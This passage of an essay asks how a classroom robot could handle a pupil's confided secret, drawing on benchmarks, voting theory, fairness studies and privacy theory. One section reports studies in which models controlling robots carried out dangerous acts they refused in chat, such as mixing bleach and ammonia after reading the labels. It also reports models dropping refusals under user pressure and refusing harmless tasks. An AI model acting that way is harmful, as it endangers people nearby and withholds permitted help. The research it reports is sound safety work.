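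The models in that study are now old. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the earlier benchmark. The models identified the most likely injury in written scenes, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74%. The models were worse at recognising risks in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller models, which robots may need because they respond faster, generally did worse.

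Five people labelled each written scene, and the researchers discarded scenes where the labels differed too much. This makes sense for a test of hazards, since the boy with the pill is in danger whatever anyone values. But it removes most value-laden decisions, including any like Mia's, where two good teachers would give different answers. A school can therefore learn very little about how a robot would treat Mia from a score of 92% on the remaining scenes.

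In a live demonstration, a model built by Sermanet and colleagues objected to cutting a banana because it was fragile, which was plainly a mistake. The model also objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing, but the researchers did not count this as a failure, since people disagree about using animals for food.

Common opinion also includes prejudice. Andrew Hundt and colleagues reported in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) that language models given robot tasks labelled people untrustworthy if they were described as "gypsy" or "mute", but not if they were described as "European" or "able-bodied". Some models also accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid. Newer models may do better, but the most recent robot tests mostly use dangerous objects, so they can't show whether a robot would be quicker to believe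 a complaint about one child than about another.

Tests of robots in caring roles cover a few more social harms. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) uses 270 harmful instructions to a robot in a patient's room, in categories that include inappropriate physical contact. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write the instructions, but it refused in three categories. They used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for those, so a model's family is a poor guide to its behavior.

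### Good reasons

A model's answers might match people's because it repeats answers that are common in its training data. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They want tests with unfamiliar cases and with variations on familiar ones, which a memorised answer would not fit. A simple test for Mia's robot would change one detail at a time. The robot's answer should probably change if Jon had threatened her, but it should not if he were called Tom.

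Other researchers score the reasoning itself. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts for what a good answer should mention or avoid. In its tests, a model's results in mathematics and programming did not predict how well it reasoned about morals. The method suits value-laden decisions because it doesn't require one correct verdict. One answer might favour keeping Mia's secret and another telling the teacher, and both could score well if they considered her trust, Jon's claim to be heard and the teacher's responsibility. The method resembles Moor's proposal to judge a robot by its justifications.

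In 2015, Malle and Scheutz, whose aim was more modest, used the example of a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying to show what a robot would have to work out before blaming someone. If she needed a shirt, she probably stole it, but if she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, she did not. They proposed a program that would look for telling words like "forgot". Current language models can handle far less obvious wording, which is a real advance for those who thought moral competence was feasible. A later section discusses whether producing such reasons amounts to understanding them. A more practical question is whether the reasons affect what the robot does.

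### From words to actions

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found that, in simulation, seven models refused dangerous tasks much less often when they controlled a robot than when they received the same tasks as text. Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) and one from Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash). One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in water, and to pour ammonia and bleach into one cup.

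| How the model took part | Share of tasks refused |
|---|---|
| A user asked it for instructions | 73% |
| It described its plan as the robot | 84% |
| It wrote a program for the robot | 25% |
| It moved the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| It set the angles of the robot's joints | 19% |

When the models described their plans in text, they refused the power bank task in 68 of 70 samples. When they controlled the grippers, they never refused it, even though they had the same list of objects, so the list can't explain the difference. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they moved the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its trials on the physical robot, although it had refused every request in text.

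The transcripts show several kinds of failure. Some models never recognised the doll as a doll. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 trials and tried to mix them in 18 of those. This pattern is troubling for a classroom robot, which could name the norm correctly and then break it. The Claude models showed the opposite pattern with the doll. They complied with every text request from a user to stab it, but mostly refused in a related robot test reported in *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026). In that test, no model refused any of the other tasks more than 5% of the time. The two studies share tasks and researchers, so the second is not independent confirmation.

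A separate test, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), found a smaller problem for some of the same models. It used eleven household and laboratory tasks in which the instruction sounds harmless but the scene makes it dangerous. In one, a family member wants a knife moved off the chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. Across six models, the share of dangerous acts rose from 14% when a user asked in chat what a robot should do to 47% when the model controlled a simulated arm. Nearly all the increase came from three open-weight models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no clear trend.

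Differences in scoring may partly explain why control of a robot made so much difference to the GPT and Claude models in one study and none in the other. Sun and colleagues counted refusals, so a robot that agreed to a dangerous task but failed to carry it out scored badly. Alt counted dangerous outcomes in the simulator, where the same failure would look safe. Alt's models could also look up records of what a container held and speak to the operator, which may have made it easier for them to stop and explain why. Both studies are small in some respects. Sun and colleagues used one wording for each task, and Alt used eleven tasks and had a language model judge many of the answers.

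Still, they agree that good behaviour in chat does not guarantee good behaviour in a robot. In 73% of Alt's dangerous episodes, the model had identified the hazard before going ahead. This weakens any safety claim based on text alone, such as Google DeepMind's (2026) statement that its robot reasoning model complies with the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (*EmbodiSafety*, 2026) likewise consider tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgements inadequate for robots.

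It is less clear what these results mean for Mia, because her robot would do nothing with its arms. It would answer her or speak to the teacher, and for a model, speaking is much closer to chat than to moving a gripper. Alt found no measurable effect from merely telling a model that it was the robot instead of asking it to advise one. But dangerous acts were about twice as common when models worked step by step, with new input after each action, as when they gave a single answer. A school day is a long series of such steps. The only direct way to find out is to stage situations like Mia's with a real robot and see what it says and to whom. (Tests of how language models handle confidential information belong with the later discussion of privacy.)

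### Wording and pressure

A few added words could change Delphi's judgments, and later language models still have some of this weakness. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the language models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. Mia's robot might therefore keep the secret if it asked its model "Should I tell the teacher?" but reveal it if it asked "Should I keep this to myself?"

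People are also sensitive to wording. Unlike a busy teacher, however, a robot's software can put a question to its model in several ways within seconds and call for a person if the answers differ. This would catch many unstable judgements, but not a mistake that the model makes however the question is worded.

Pressure from users is harder to deal with. When a model in Alt's study declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, first reassuring it, then claiming authority, and finally complaining about the consequences of refusing and repeating the request. None of these messages contained new information about the hazard. Models reversed their refusals about twice as often when they controlled the robot as when they were chatting. Children are good at this kind of persistence, and Jon could easily tell the robot that the teacher had said copying was fine.

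Simply training robots to hold firm against pleas would cause other problems. The safest models in Alt's study also showed signs of refusing harmless tasks, and teachers would soon stop using a robot that fetched them over every wooden spoon. A plea may also contain a reason. When Mia begs, she reveals how much the secret matters to her, and if she mentions a threat, the robot should reconsider. The robot needs to respond to new information in a plea and ignore mere repetition, but Alt's script tests only whether models ignore repetition.

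### Whose norms

Norms differ between countries and between schools on the same street. Malle argues that a robot should therefore learn the norms of its community, as a newborn child does. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and cultures differ, and they want people to review and edit the rules before using them. Editing rules is more practical for a school than retraining a model. If its teachers treat confidences more strictly than others do, they can add a sentence saying so.

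The sentence will not determine every decision, because the model's interpretation of it also depends on all the other text it has learned from. "Respect pupils' confidences" may mean one thing to the staff and something else in the books and websites of another country. The school could compare the model's answers on a few dozen past incidents with what its teachers decided, and rewrite the rules where the two differ. It could also have the robot record local norms in Sarathy and colleagues' format and ask the teacher whenever the interval is wide.

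But a school contains communities with different norms. If half the parents expect to hear about copying and the other half want children to sort it out themselves, the interval will narrow around the middle, and the robot will not learn what to do by watching more people.

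## Weighing the interests of several people

When the parents at Mia's school disagree about copying, the robot still has to act, and any choice will suit some people better than others. An aggregation rule turns several people's interests or preferences into one choice. To use one, the robot needs a list of the people to consider, an estimate of how each option would affect each of them, and a common scale on which a point means as much for Mia as for her teacher.

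The table gives invented scores for how each of the robot's three options would affect each person, from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). Each of the last three columns shows the result of applying a different rule to these scores.

| Robot's action | Mia | Jon | Classmates | Teacher | Sum | Lowest score | Sum with Mia and Jon counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 33 |
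| Tell the teacher | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 22 | 2 | 27 |
| Urge Mia to tell | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |

If the robot chooses the option with the highest unweighted total, it tells the teacher. If it protects whoever would fare worst, it urges Mia to tell, because nobody then scores below 5. If the school decides that Mia and Jon should count double because the matter mainly concerns them, the robot keeps the secret. A vote between keeping the secret and telling the teacher would end in a tie, with Mia and Jon on one side and the classmates and the teacher on the other.

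This arithmetic is simple. The moral question is which column to use, and a person would have to decide that even if a robot could predict everyone's feelings perfectly.

A designer cannot make urging Mia the sole winner by adjusting the weights. For each person, it scores exactly halfway between the other two options, as Jon's 5 is halfway between 7 and 3, so its weighted sum is always halfway between theirs and can at best tie with them. A designer who thinks the robot should urge Mia needs a different kind of rule. She could multiply the scores, which gives 112 for keeping the secret, 432 for telling the teacher and 625 for urging Mia. Economists call this product Nash welfare. Halpern, Micha and colleagues illustrate it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) with two answers from a language model, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the people and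 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the answer that treats everybody alike.

### Who counts, and how much

The table counts the classmates as one person. If the 23 classmates besides Mia and Jon in a class of 25 are counted separately, telling the teacher scores 198, urging Mia 130 and keeping the secret 62. Keeping the secret would score highest only if Mia and Jon were each given nearly 15 times a classmate's weight. Counting classmates separately is only right if each has as much at stake as the scores imply, and most of the 23 may hardly notice what happens to Jon. Either way of counting is defensible, but whoever draws up the table has to choose one.

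Jon's 7 for secrecy presumably reflects both his interest in not being accused on one child's word and the advantage of getting away with copying. A school may well refuse to count that advantage. If this lowers his 7 to a 3 and leaves his other scores unchanged, counting the two children double no longer makes keeping the secret the highest-scoring option. It would score 25, behind telling the teacher (27) and urging Mia (30).

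The common scale is even harder to defend. Mia may suffer far more from a breach of confidence than her teacher would from undetected cheating, or she may just express herself strongly. If one of her points is worth 1.67 of anybody else's, all three options tie, and if it is worth more, the sum favours keeping the secret, but no instrument measures that ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) recounts that the economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Yet teachers compare children's distress every day, and few parents would accept a teacher who claimed that this was impossible.

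### Limits that no total can override

With a plain sum, a large enough benefit to some people can justify almost anything done to another. This was the Andersons' objection to Jeremy, their pleasure-counting program. One remedy is to treat certain rights as limits, so that the robot discards every option that violates a right before applying its rule to the rest. If children at this school have a right that the robot not repeat their confidences (except when somebody is in danger, which the next section covers), it can't tell the teacher. It then chooses urging Mia, with 20 points, over silence, with 18.

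Limits also cause problems. No benefit can outweigh a right of this kind, so even a trivial breach rules out an option that would do a great deal of good. Rights can also conflict, as the rules about confidences and copying did. If the teacher has a right to know what the robot learns about her pupils, the robot can't stay silent either, and urging Mia is an option only until she refuses.

A school might instead set a floor, a minimum score that each person must receive. A floor of 2 rules out only silence, which gives the teacher 1. Of the remaining options, telling the teacher has the highest total, so the robot does that. Raising the floor to 3 changes the decision to urging Mia to speak, because telling the teacher gives Mia only 2.

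### What rankings can and cannot settle

Since a common scale is hard to defend, a school might ask people only to rank the options. With these four stakeholders, rankings would give the robot no basis for choosing. Mia and Jon put keeping the secret first and telling the teacher last, and the other two have the reverse order, so every pair of options splits the four evenly.

An odd number of voters would prevent such ties, but it can produce something worse. Imagine that three people have a say.

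| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Keep the secret | Urge Mia | Tell the teacher |
| Teacher | Urge Mia | Tell the teacher | Keep the secret |
| Mia's mother | Tell the teacher | Keep the secret | Urge Mia |

Mia's mother wants the teacher to know, but she would rather the robot keep the secret than press her daughter to report a classmate. Each person's ranking is sensible. Yet two of the three people prefer keeping the secret to urging Mia, two prefer urging Mia to telling the teacher, and two prefer telling the teacher to keeping the secret. Whatever the robot does, a majority would prefer a different option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the robot compared two options and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win, so whoever set the order of the comparisons would decide the outcome.

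Arrow proved that no cleverer way of combining rankings avoids all such trouble. He listed conditions that a rule for ranking three or more options might reasonably have to meet:

- It works for any combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- No single person's preferences always settle the group's.
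- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No rule meets all five conditions, and breaking the last one can have strange results. Under the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, each person's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it. Suppose five people choose between keeping the secret and telling the teacher now, and three of them prefer to keep it, so the robot does. Then somebody adds a third option, telling the teacher after the lesson, and all five rank it just below telling her now. Keeping the secret gets 6 points, telling her now gets 7 and telling her later gets 2. Nobody has changed their mind about the original two options, but the robot now tells the teacher.

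The theorem applies to a staff meeting as much as to a robot, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also covers only rules that work from rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two ways to avoid its result. People can grade the options, or the rule can use Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which allows comparisons between people's utilities, as the scores for Mia and the others did. Arrow also required a rule to handle every combination of rankings, while a single school may seldom produce a cycle. Even so, every voting rule a robot could use is imperfect, and someone has to choose among them.

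Halpern and colleagues describe another response to cycles, called a maximal lottery. The robot would choose at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would beat it by majority preference on average. In the cycle above, each option would have a one-in-three chance. Drawing lots is a familiar way to decide who goes first in a game, but it would probably satisfy nobody as an explanation of what happened to a child's secret.

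### Collecting the votes beforehand

A robot cannot hold a vote each time it must decide what to do about a whispering child. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed collecting people's preferences in advance, and built a system that does this for driverless cars whose brakes have failed. Voters first compare pairs of outcomes. Software uses these comparisons to learn a model of each voter's preferences, based on features such as the number and age of the victims, and then merges the models into one. When a dilemma arises, the car uses the merged model to predict how the voters would rank its options, and applies a voting rule to choose one. The data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 each. The researchers reserved voting for cases that neither engineering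 nor the law could settle.

They also proved that, under their model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will accept the option with the highest typical score in the merged model. In Mia's case, by contrast, the rule decides the outcome. The results differ because the merged model gives each option one typical score and treats disagreement as random variation around it. If software merged the four stakeholders by averaging their scores, keeping the secret would get 4.5, urging Mia 5 and telling the teacher 5.5. All the common voting rules would then accept telling the teacher, even though the four people are evenly split on every pair of options. The moral choice would be made in the merging step, where fewer people will notice it.

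One argument for such votes is that individual people's moral mistakes may cancel out in a large group, a point Noothigattu and colleagues take from a position paper by Conitzer and others. This may well be true of personal quirks, but not of a prejudice that most voters share. Freedman and colleagues used votes more cautiously. They asked 289 people to compare eight types of kidney patient, and used the answers only to break ties between plans that already matched as many patients as possible. A school could likewise reserve votes for cases that its own rules leave open.

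A robot that runs on a language model probably already has an aggregation rule. Developers commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, and train software to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. Halpern and colleagues explain that an idealised version of this method, with unlimited comparisons, ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It also has the weakness from the five-person example. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many versions of "tell the teacher" were sampled.

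These comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If half of them prefer one answer and half the other, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be bitterly divided. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish these cases, under some assumptions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends using the theory of voting to decide who should give such feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. For a classroom robot, who gives the feedback matters most, because the people who made the comparisons were probably not Mia's parents, teachers or classmates.

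### Dividing a robot's attention

A classroom robot will mostly weigh interests in smaller matters than secrets, such as whom to help first. In the University of Gothenburg's *The rise of automated teaching technologies*, education researcher Neil Selwyn discusses an "ethical dilemma of the robot teacher" in which an automated system has to send the teacher either to a struggling girl who rarely attends school or to a boy at the top of the class. If the system maximised total benefit, it would send the teacher to whichever student learns more per minute of help, which could be either. If it protected the worst-off, it would choose the girl. If it gave equal shares, the boy would get as much time as the girl even if he didn't need it.

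A robot can also combine a total with a floor. In a study by Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, software shared out turns between two people playing Tetris as a team, without knowing at first who was better. It estimated each player's skill from the scores so far and added a bonus of

2√(ln 30 / *n*),

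where 30 is the number of turns in the game and *n* is the number the player has had. The bonus falls from about 2.6 after two turns to 1.2 after ten, on a scale where skill runs from 0 to 1, so the software does not give up on anyone after one bad turn. Over a long game, however, such a method hardly ever chooses the weaker player. The researchers therefore guaranteed each player a minimum share. With a minimum of 25%, each player had one fixed turn in every four, and the software gave the other two to whoever had the higher estimate. With 33%, it had one turn in three to assign freely, and with 50% the players simply alternated.

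The researchers recruited 290 adults online and analysed the answers of 282. Weaker players trusted the system significantly more with a minimum of 33% than with 25%. Neither the team scores nor the weaker players' ratings of fairness differed significantly between the three versions. The higher minimum seemed to increase trust without lowering scores much, though the study could have missed a modest loss in points. Some weaker players thought it right that the better player had more turns, since the aim was a high team score. That reasoning applies poorly to a school, where a weak reader needs turns to improve. The study also involved no physical robot.

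In another experiment, people rated a physically present robot as much less fair, and trusted it less, after it favoured one player in a game. Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 40 people play Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter while a Nao robot helped one side or the other. In the first game, Nao divided its help equally. In the next two, it helped only one player for half of the two minutes. Participants rated the fairness of Nao's support at 3.48 out of 5 after the equal game and at about 1.6 after each unequal one. Their moral trust in Nao fell from 4.21 to about 2.6. Over the three games, the people Nao favoured gave higher fairness ratings than those it neglected (2.45 against 1.96), but the difference was not statistically significant. The equal game always came first, which may explain part of the drop.

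Equal help afterwards did not clearly undo the effect of unequal treatment. When the one-sided minute came first, ratings fell from 2.88 at the start to 1.92 halfway, and after a minute of equal help they were only 2.22, which was not a significant recovery. A robot that spends the first half of a lesson with the weakest readers might therefore seem unfair to everyone else, even if it balances its attention later. Participants had to guess why Nao favoured one player, so a robot that explained its reasons might seem fairer.

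Equal treatment can also mean different things. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) compared two definitions, one in which each team member does the same number of tasks and one in which each makes the same effort. People preferred robot teams that shared the work fairly under either definition. In a classroom, a robot could similarly give every pupil ten minutes of help, or give each pupil as much help as they need to finish the exercise. Most research pairs one robot with one person, as Claure (2024) points out in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*. This is partly why there is little evidence on which approach a whole class would accept.

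### What teachers and parents want

In *Robots in education*, Smakman (2023) examined what people would accept from robots in schools more directly than research on adults playing video games can. He reviewed 256 studies, held focus groups with 118 people, including parents, teachers, children, policymakers and robotics industry representatives, and analysed 515 questionnaire responses. He also interviewed teachers who had supervised more than 2,500 children with robots. Every group saw social robots as potentially valuable, but many people worried about children's social and emotional development. People with low incomes were more sceptical, and age and education also predicted people's moral views. A school that consults only the parents who come to meetings could therefore get a misleading picture. The project's page, HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht's *Robots in Education*, lists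 a paper that distinguishes five attitudes towards social robots (enthusiast, practical, troubled, sceptic and mindfully positive). Averaging people's views could also mislead a school, because a rule halfway between the enthusiasts and the sceptics might suit neither.

Even when everybody accepts a principle, they can still be unsure how to apply it. *Teachers' Perspectives on Social Robots in Education* (van Ewijk, Smakman and Konijn, 2020) describes focus groups with 18 Dutch primary teachers, who all agreed that every child has an equal right to work with a robot. One teacher then asked how this would work with about 30 pupils, and whether only the strong, the weak or the average ones would use the robot or everyone would get ten minutes once every four weeks. Ten minutes each adds up to five hours of robot time, which could instead give the ten weakest pupils half an hour each. When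 someone suggested letting half the class work with the robot, another teacher objected that this would create two parallel classes.

Children given equal time may not benefit equally, either. One of the teachers feared that a pupil who has to work harder than others would give up if the robot kept telling him he was wrong. Another thought a robot's patience would make some children feel safe.

The teachers had interests too. They accepted that parents may see what a robot records, but some wanted to see it first, partly so that parents could not blame them for missing something. The teacher's 9 for telling, in the table about Mia, might partly reflect a similar wish to avoid blame. The school would have to decide whether that wish counts, as it had to with Jon's wish to get away with copying.

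Studies elsewhere found similar concerns. In *Identifying Functions and Behaviours of Social Robots during Learning Activities*, Ceha, Law and colleagues (2021) worked with five Canadian teachers, who were mostly positive about having a robot in lessons. The paper also summarises focus groups with 77 trainee and practising teachers in Sweden, Portugal and the United Kingdom, who worried about pupils' privacy, unclear boundaries between the teacher's role and the robot's, and confusion over responsibility. Preschool teachers in the United States suggested using a robot to teach children to share and take turns.

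These studies are mostly about robots in schools in general. To fill in a table like Mia's, a school would have to ask its own parents, teachers and pupils about cases like hers.

### Setting the rule openly

People who think robots could manage this step can reply that a school needs only a rule it can state and defend, even if the rule is imperfect. The school and parents might decide together that the robot first rules out any option that violates a listed right, then protects whoever would fare worst, and uses the sum only to break ties. For help during lessons, the school might guarantee every pupil a minimum share and distribute the rest by need. Parents could read such a rule, pupils could complain about it, and the school could change it next term. A teacher's weighting is much harder to inspect, and it may vary with her mood or with how much she likes Jon.

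The main objection is that the right weights vary from case to case. In Selwyn's essay for the University of Gothenburg, teachers quickly lose patience with dilemmas like the one about the struggling girl and the top pupil. They want to know about the pupils' personalities and home lives, the task, the time of year and what sort of day everyone has had. Like the particularists, Selwyn doubts that anyone could turn such decisions into written rules.

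Much of this information can change the scores without changing the rule. If Jon's parents are separating and a scene at school would upset him badly, his score for telling the teacher might drop from 3 to 0. The sum for telling her would then fall from 22 to 19, one point below the sum for urging Mia. The weights stay the same, and only the estimate of the harm to Jon changes. This answers part of the objection, although the robot would first have to learn about the separation, and Jon's family may not want it to know.

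Other facts do seem to change the weights. Suppose Mia had sold Jon her answers for weeks before she complained. She would be just as upset if the robot told the teacher, but many teachers would give her wish for secrecy less weight. The school can add a rule for this case and for each new one, but its list of exceptions would then keep growing, as it does with the rule "report cheating".

A school that uses past incidents to check a language model could also use them to see how serious this problem is. Several teachers could score how each option would have affected each person, and someone could then check whether any fixed rule reproduces the teachers' decisions. If the teachers often preferred a compromise like urging Mia, where everyone scores halfway between the extremes, no weighted sum would explain their choices. If no simple rule fitted, the teachers might be inconsistent, or they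 might be responding to something the scores leave out.

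## What a robot may record and whom it may tell

If the robot knew that Jon's parents were separating, it could weigh his interests better, but it might also tell the wrong person. Most of what a classroom robot senses is similarly useful and risky. A school that uses the robot therefore takes on a privacy risk, and the robot has to decide many times a day what to keep and whom to tell.

### Why robots differ from other school technology

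A laptop collects little about a pupil until she opens it and types. Drobnjak, Terzic and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy in the Age of Robotics* that a robot needs no such deliberate act. Its cameras and microphones run while it moves about, so they also pick up children who are not using it. Pupils and teachers can't easily tell whether it is using a camera to avoid a chair or to recognise a face. The legal scholar Ryan Calo adds that people may tell a social-seeming machine things they would not tell a computer.

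Takayuki Kanda's robot Robovie recognised pupils by their radio tags, counted their visits, and inferred groups of friends from who came together. A pupil who always came alone would be easy to find in such a record. The teacher probably knew most of this already, but her knowledge was not in a file that somebody could copy. The "secrets" Robovie offered kept the children coming, which enlarged the record.

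Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, asks whether the norms that cover simple data about people are enough for the new information that software infers from it. For example, parents who agreed to their children wearing name tags may not have agreed to software using the tags to map the children's friendships.

Daniel Szafir and Bilge Mutlu built a storytelling robot that raised its voice when a listener's brain signals, measured by an EEG headset, suggested flagging attention. A bored pupil can normally look at the teacher while thinking about something else, but the headset takes that option away. The robot only needed the signal for a moment and could then have discarded it. Storing it would create a record of every minute in which a child's mind wandered. Affectiva once developed a wristband that measured arousal through the skin, and people suggested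 using it as an "engagement pedometer" for pupils. A teacher who disliked a child's eye-rolling could use such a record to support her complaint.

### Where information may go

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so keeping information secret is only one way of respecting privacy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the legitimate norms of its setting. For example, patients tell doctors their symptoms, but doctors do not tell the patients' employers. Nissenbaum (2007) also mentions schools, where norms govern what teachers may ask about pupils and what they may tell parents.

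To compare an information flow with a norm, one has to specify five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and what Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law". Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. People in a street can usually see who is looking at them, but they cannot see who is watching through a video camera, even if it records only what any passer-by could see. Similarly, Mia can see the robot but not whoever reads its log that evening.

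The table applies the parameters to three things the robot might do with her whisper.

| | Tell the teacher | Tell Mia's parents | Send it to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The robot | The robot | The robot |
| Subject | Jon, and Mia as the informant | Jon, and Mia as the informant | Both, and any child within earshot |
| Type of information | Conduct in schoolwork | Trouble with a classmate | A recording or transcript |
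| Condition | Mia begged for secrecy, but the teacher is in charge | Mia begged for secrecy, but parents expect news of their own child | A contract that Mia has never seen |

Mia's plea mainly concerns the fact that she told on Jon, rather than her report that he copies. The robot could therefore suggest that the teacher look at both exercise books without saying why, although Jon might still guess who told. Mia's parents have a fair claim to hear that she is unhappy, but a much weaker one to hear what another family's child did.

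The manufacturer has the weakest claim to the information but may well receive it first. In Sievers's biology lessons, the program sent whatever Pepper heard to OpenAI's model as text. With this design, a company's computers would receive Mia's words before the robot had decided whether to tell her teacher. The school therefore has to decide whether to allow this transfer when it chooses the robot.

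Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster (2019), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulations*, asked 195 American parents of children aged 3 to 13 about 1,056 flows of information from connected toys, including a toy robot, to manufacturers and other companies. Parents tended to accept data collection if it was done to protect a child's safety, but not the same collection without that condition.

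Some flows of information fit no existing norm. The *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* on privaci.info calls this a lacuna, as opposed to conformance or breach. A secret that a child tells a robot may be one, because nobody has had long enough to settle whether Mia's robot resembles a friend, a member of staff or a diary.

Nissenbaum proposes judging any norm by the interests it affects, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. If patients feared that their doctors would repeat what they said, they might lie or stay away, which would defeat the purpose of medicine. Similarly, children who learned that the robot reported everything would presumably stop confiding in it, even about things an adult urgently needs to know. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms deserve protection because they reflect a settled compromise, but she concedes that they may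 instead reflect the wishes of the powerful, who in a school would usually be the adults.

### Writing a privacy norm as a formula

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into logic, so that a program could check whether a flow complied with a set of norms. Nissenbaum was one of the four authors. Their norms come in two kinds. A positive norm permits a flow *if* some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it *only if* some condition holds. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, describe how the two kinds combine. A message may pass when at least one positive norm and all the negative norms are satisfied:

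send(*p*₁, *p*₂, *m*) → (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)

Here *p*₁ is the sender, *p*₂ the recipient and *m* the message. The arrow means "only if", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Mia's school might begin with one norm of each kind:

P₁ = robot(*p*₁) ∧ teacher(*p*₂) ∧ schoolwork(*m*)

N₁ = confided(*q*, *m*) → agreed(*q*, *m*)

P₁ allows the robot to tell the teacher about schoolwork. Under N₁, if a child *q* told the robot something in confidence, the robot may share it only if *q* has since agreed. Jon's copying concerns schoolwork, so it satisfies P₁. But Mia told the robot about it in confidence and has not agreed to share it, so N₁ forbids the robot to tell the teacher. The robot may still urge her to agree, and can tell the teacher if she does. It may not tell the manufacturer anything, because no positive norm mentions the manufacturer.

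The logic can check such conditions only after somebody has supplied the facts. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017) gives a school example, lei(bob, grade, alice), which records a person's earlier judgement that Bob has a legitimate educational interest in Alice's grades. DeYoung and colleagues formalised large parts of two American privacy laws, but had to leave out clauses that did not regulate specific actions, such as a duty to establish "appropriate standards". A school's instruction to its robot to "use discretion" would be hard to formalise for the same reason.

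The norms can come from the people they affect. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) proposed collecting users' privacy expectations and translating them into rules that a program can apply. This would suit a school, though parents who disagreed about copying may also disagree about what a robot should keep confidential.

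### When the secret is that an adult hits her

Suppose Mia instead whispers that her uncle hits her, and again begs the robot not to tell. A good response would now be very different. Schools have safeguarding duties, which require them to protect children from abuse and neglect. England's statutory guidance, *Keeping children safe in education*, instructs staff never to promise a child that they will keep a report of abuse to themselves. Every American state legally requires certain people to report suspected abuse, and nearly all include teachers. Reporters generally need only a reasonable suspicion, not proof.

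The robot must not keep Mia's secret, even if it has already promised to. Mia cannot judge how much danger she is in, and the same man may be a danger to other children. She may even be asking for secrecy because he told her to keep quiet. Children also often ask for the promise before they reveal the secret, so the robot would not know what it was agreeing to hide. A trained teacher avoids this by saying early that she may have to tell someone who can help. A robot could easily say the same whenever a child offers it a secret, and the school could explain the rule to the class when the robot arrives.

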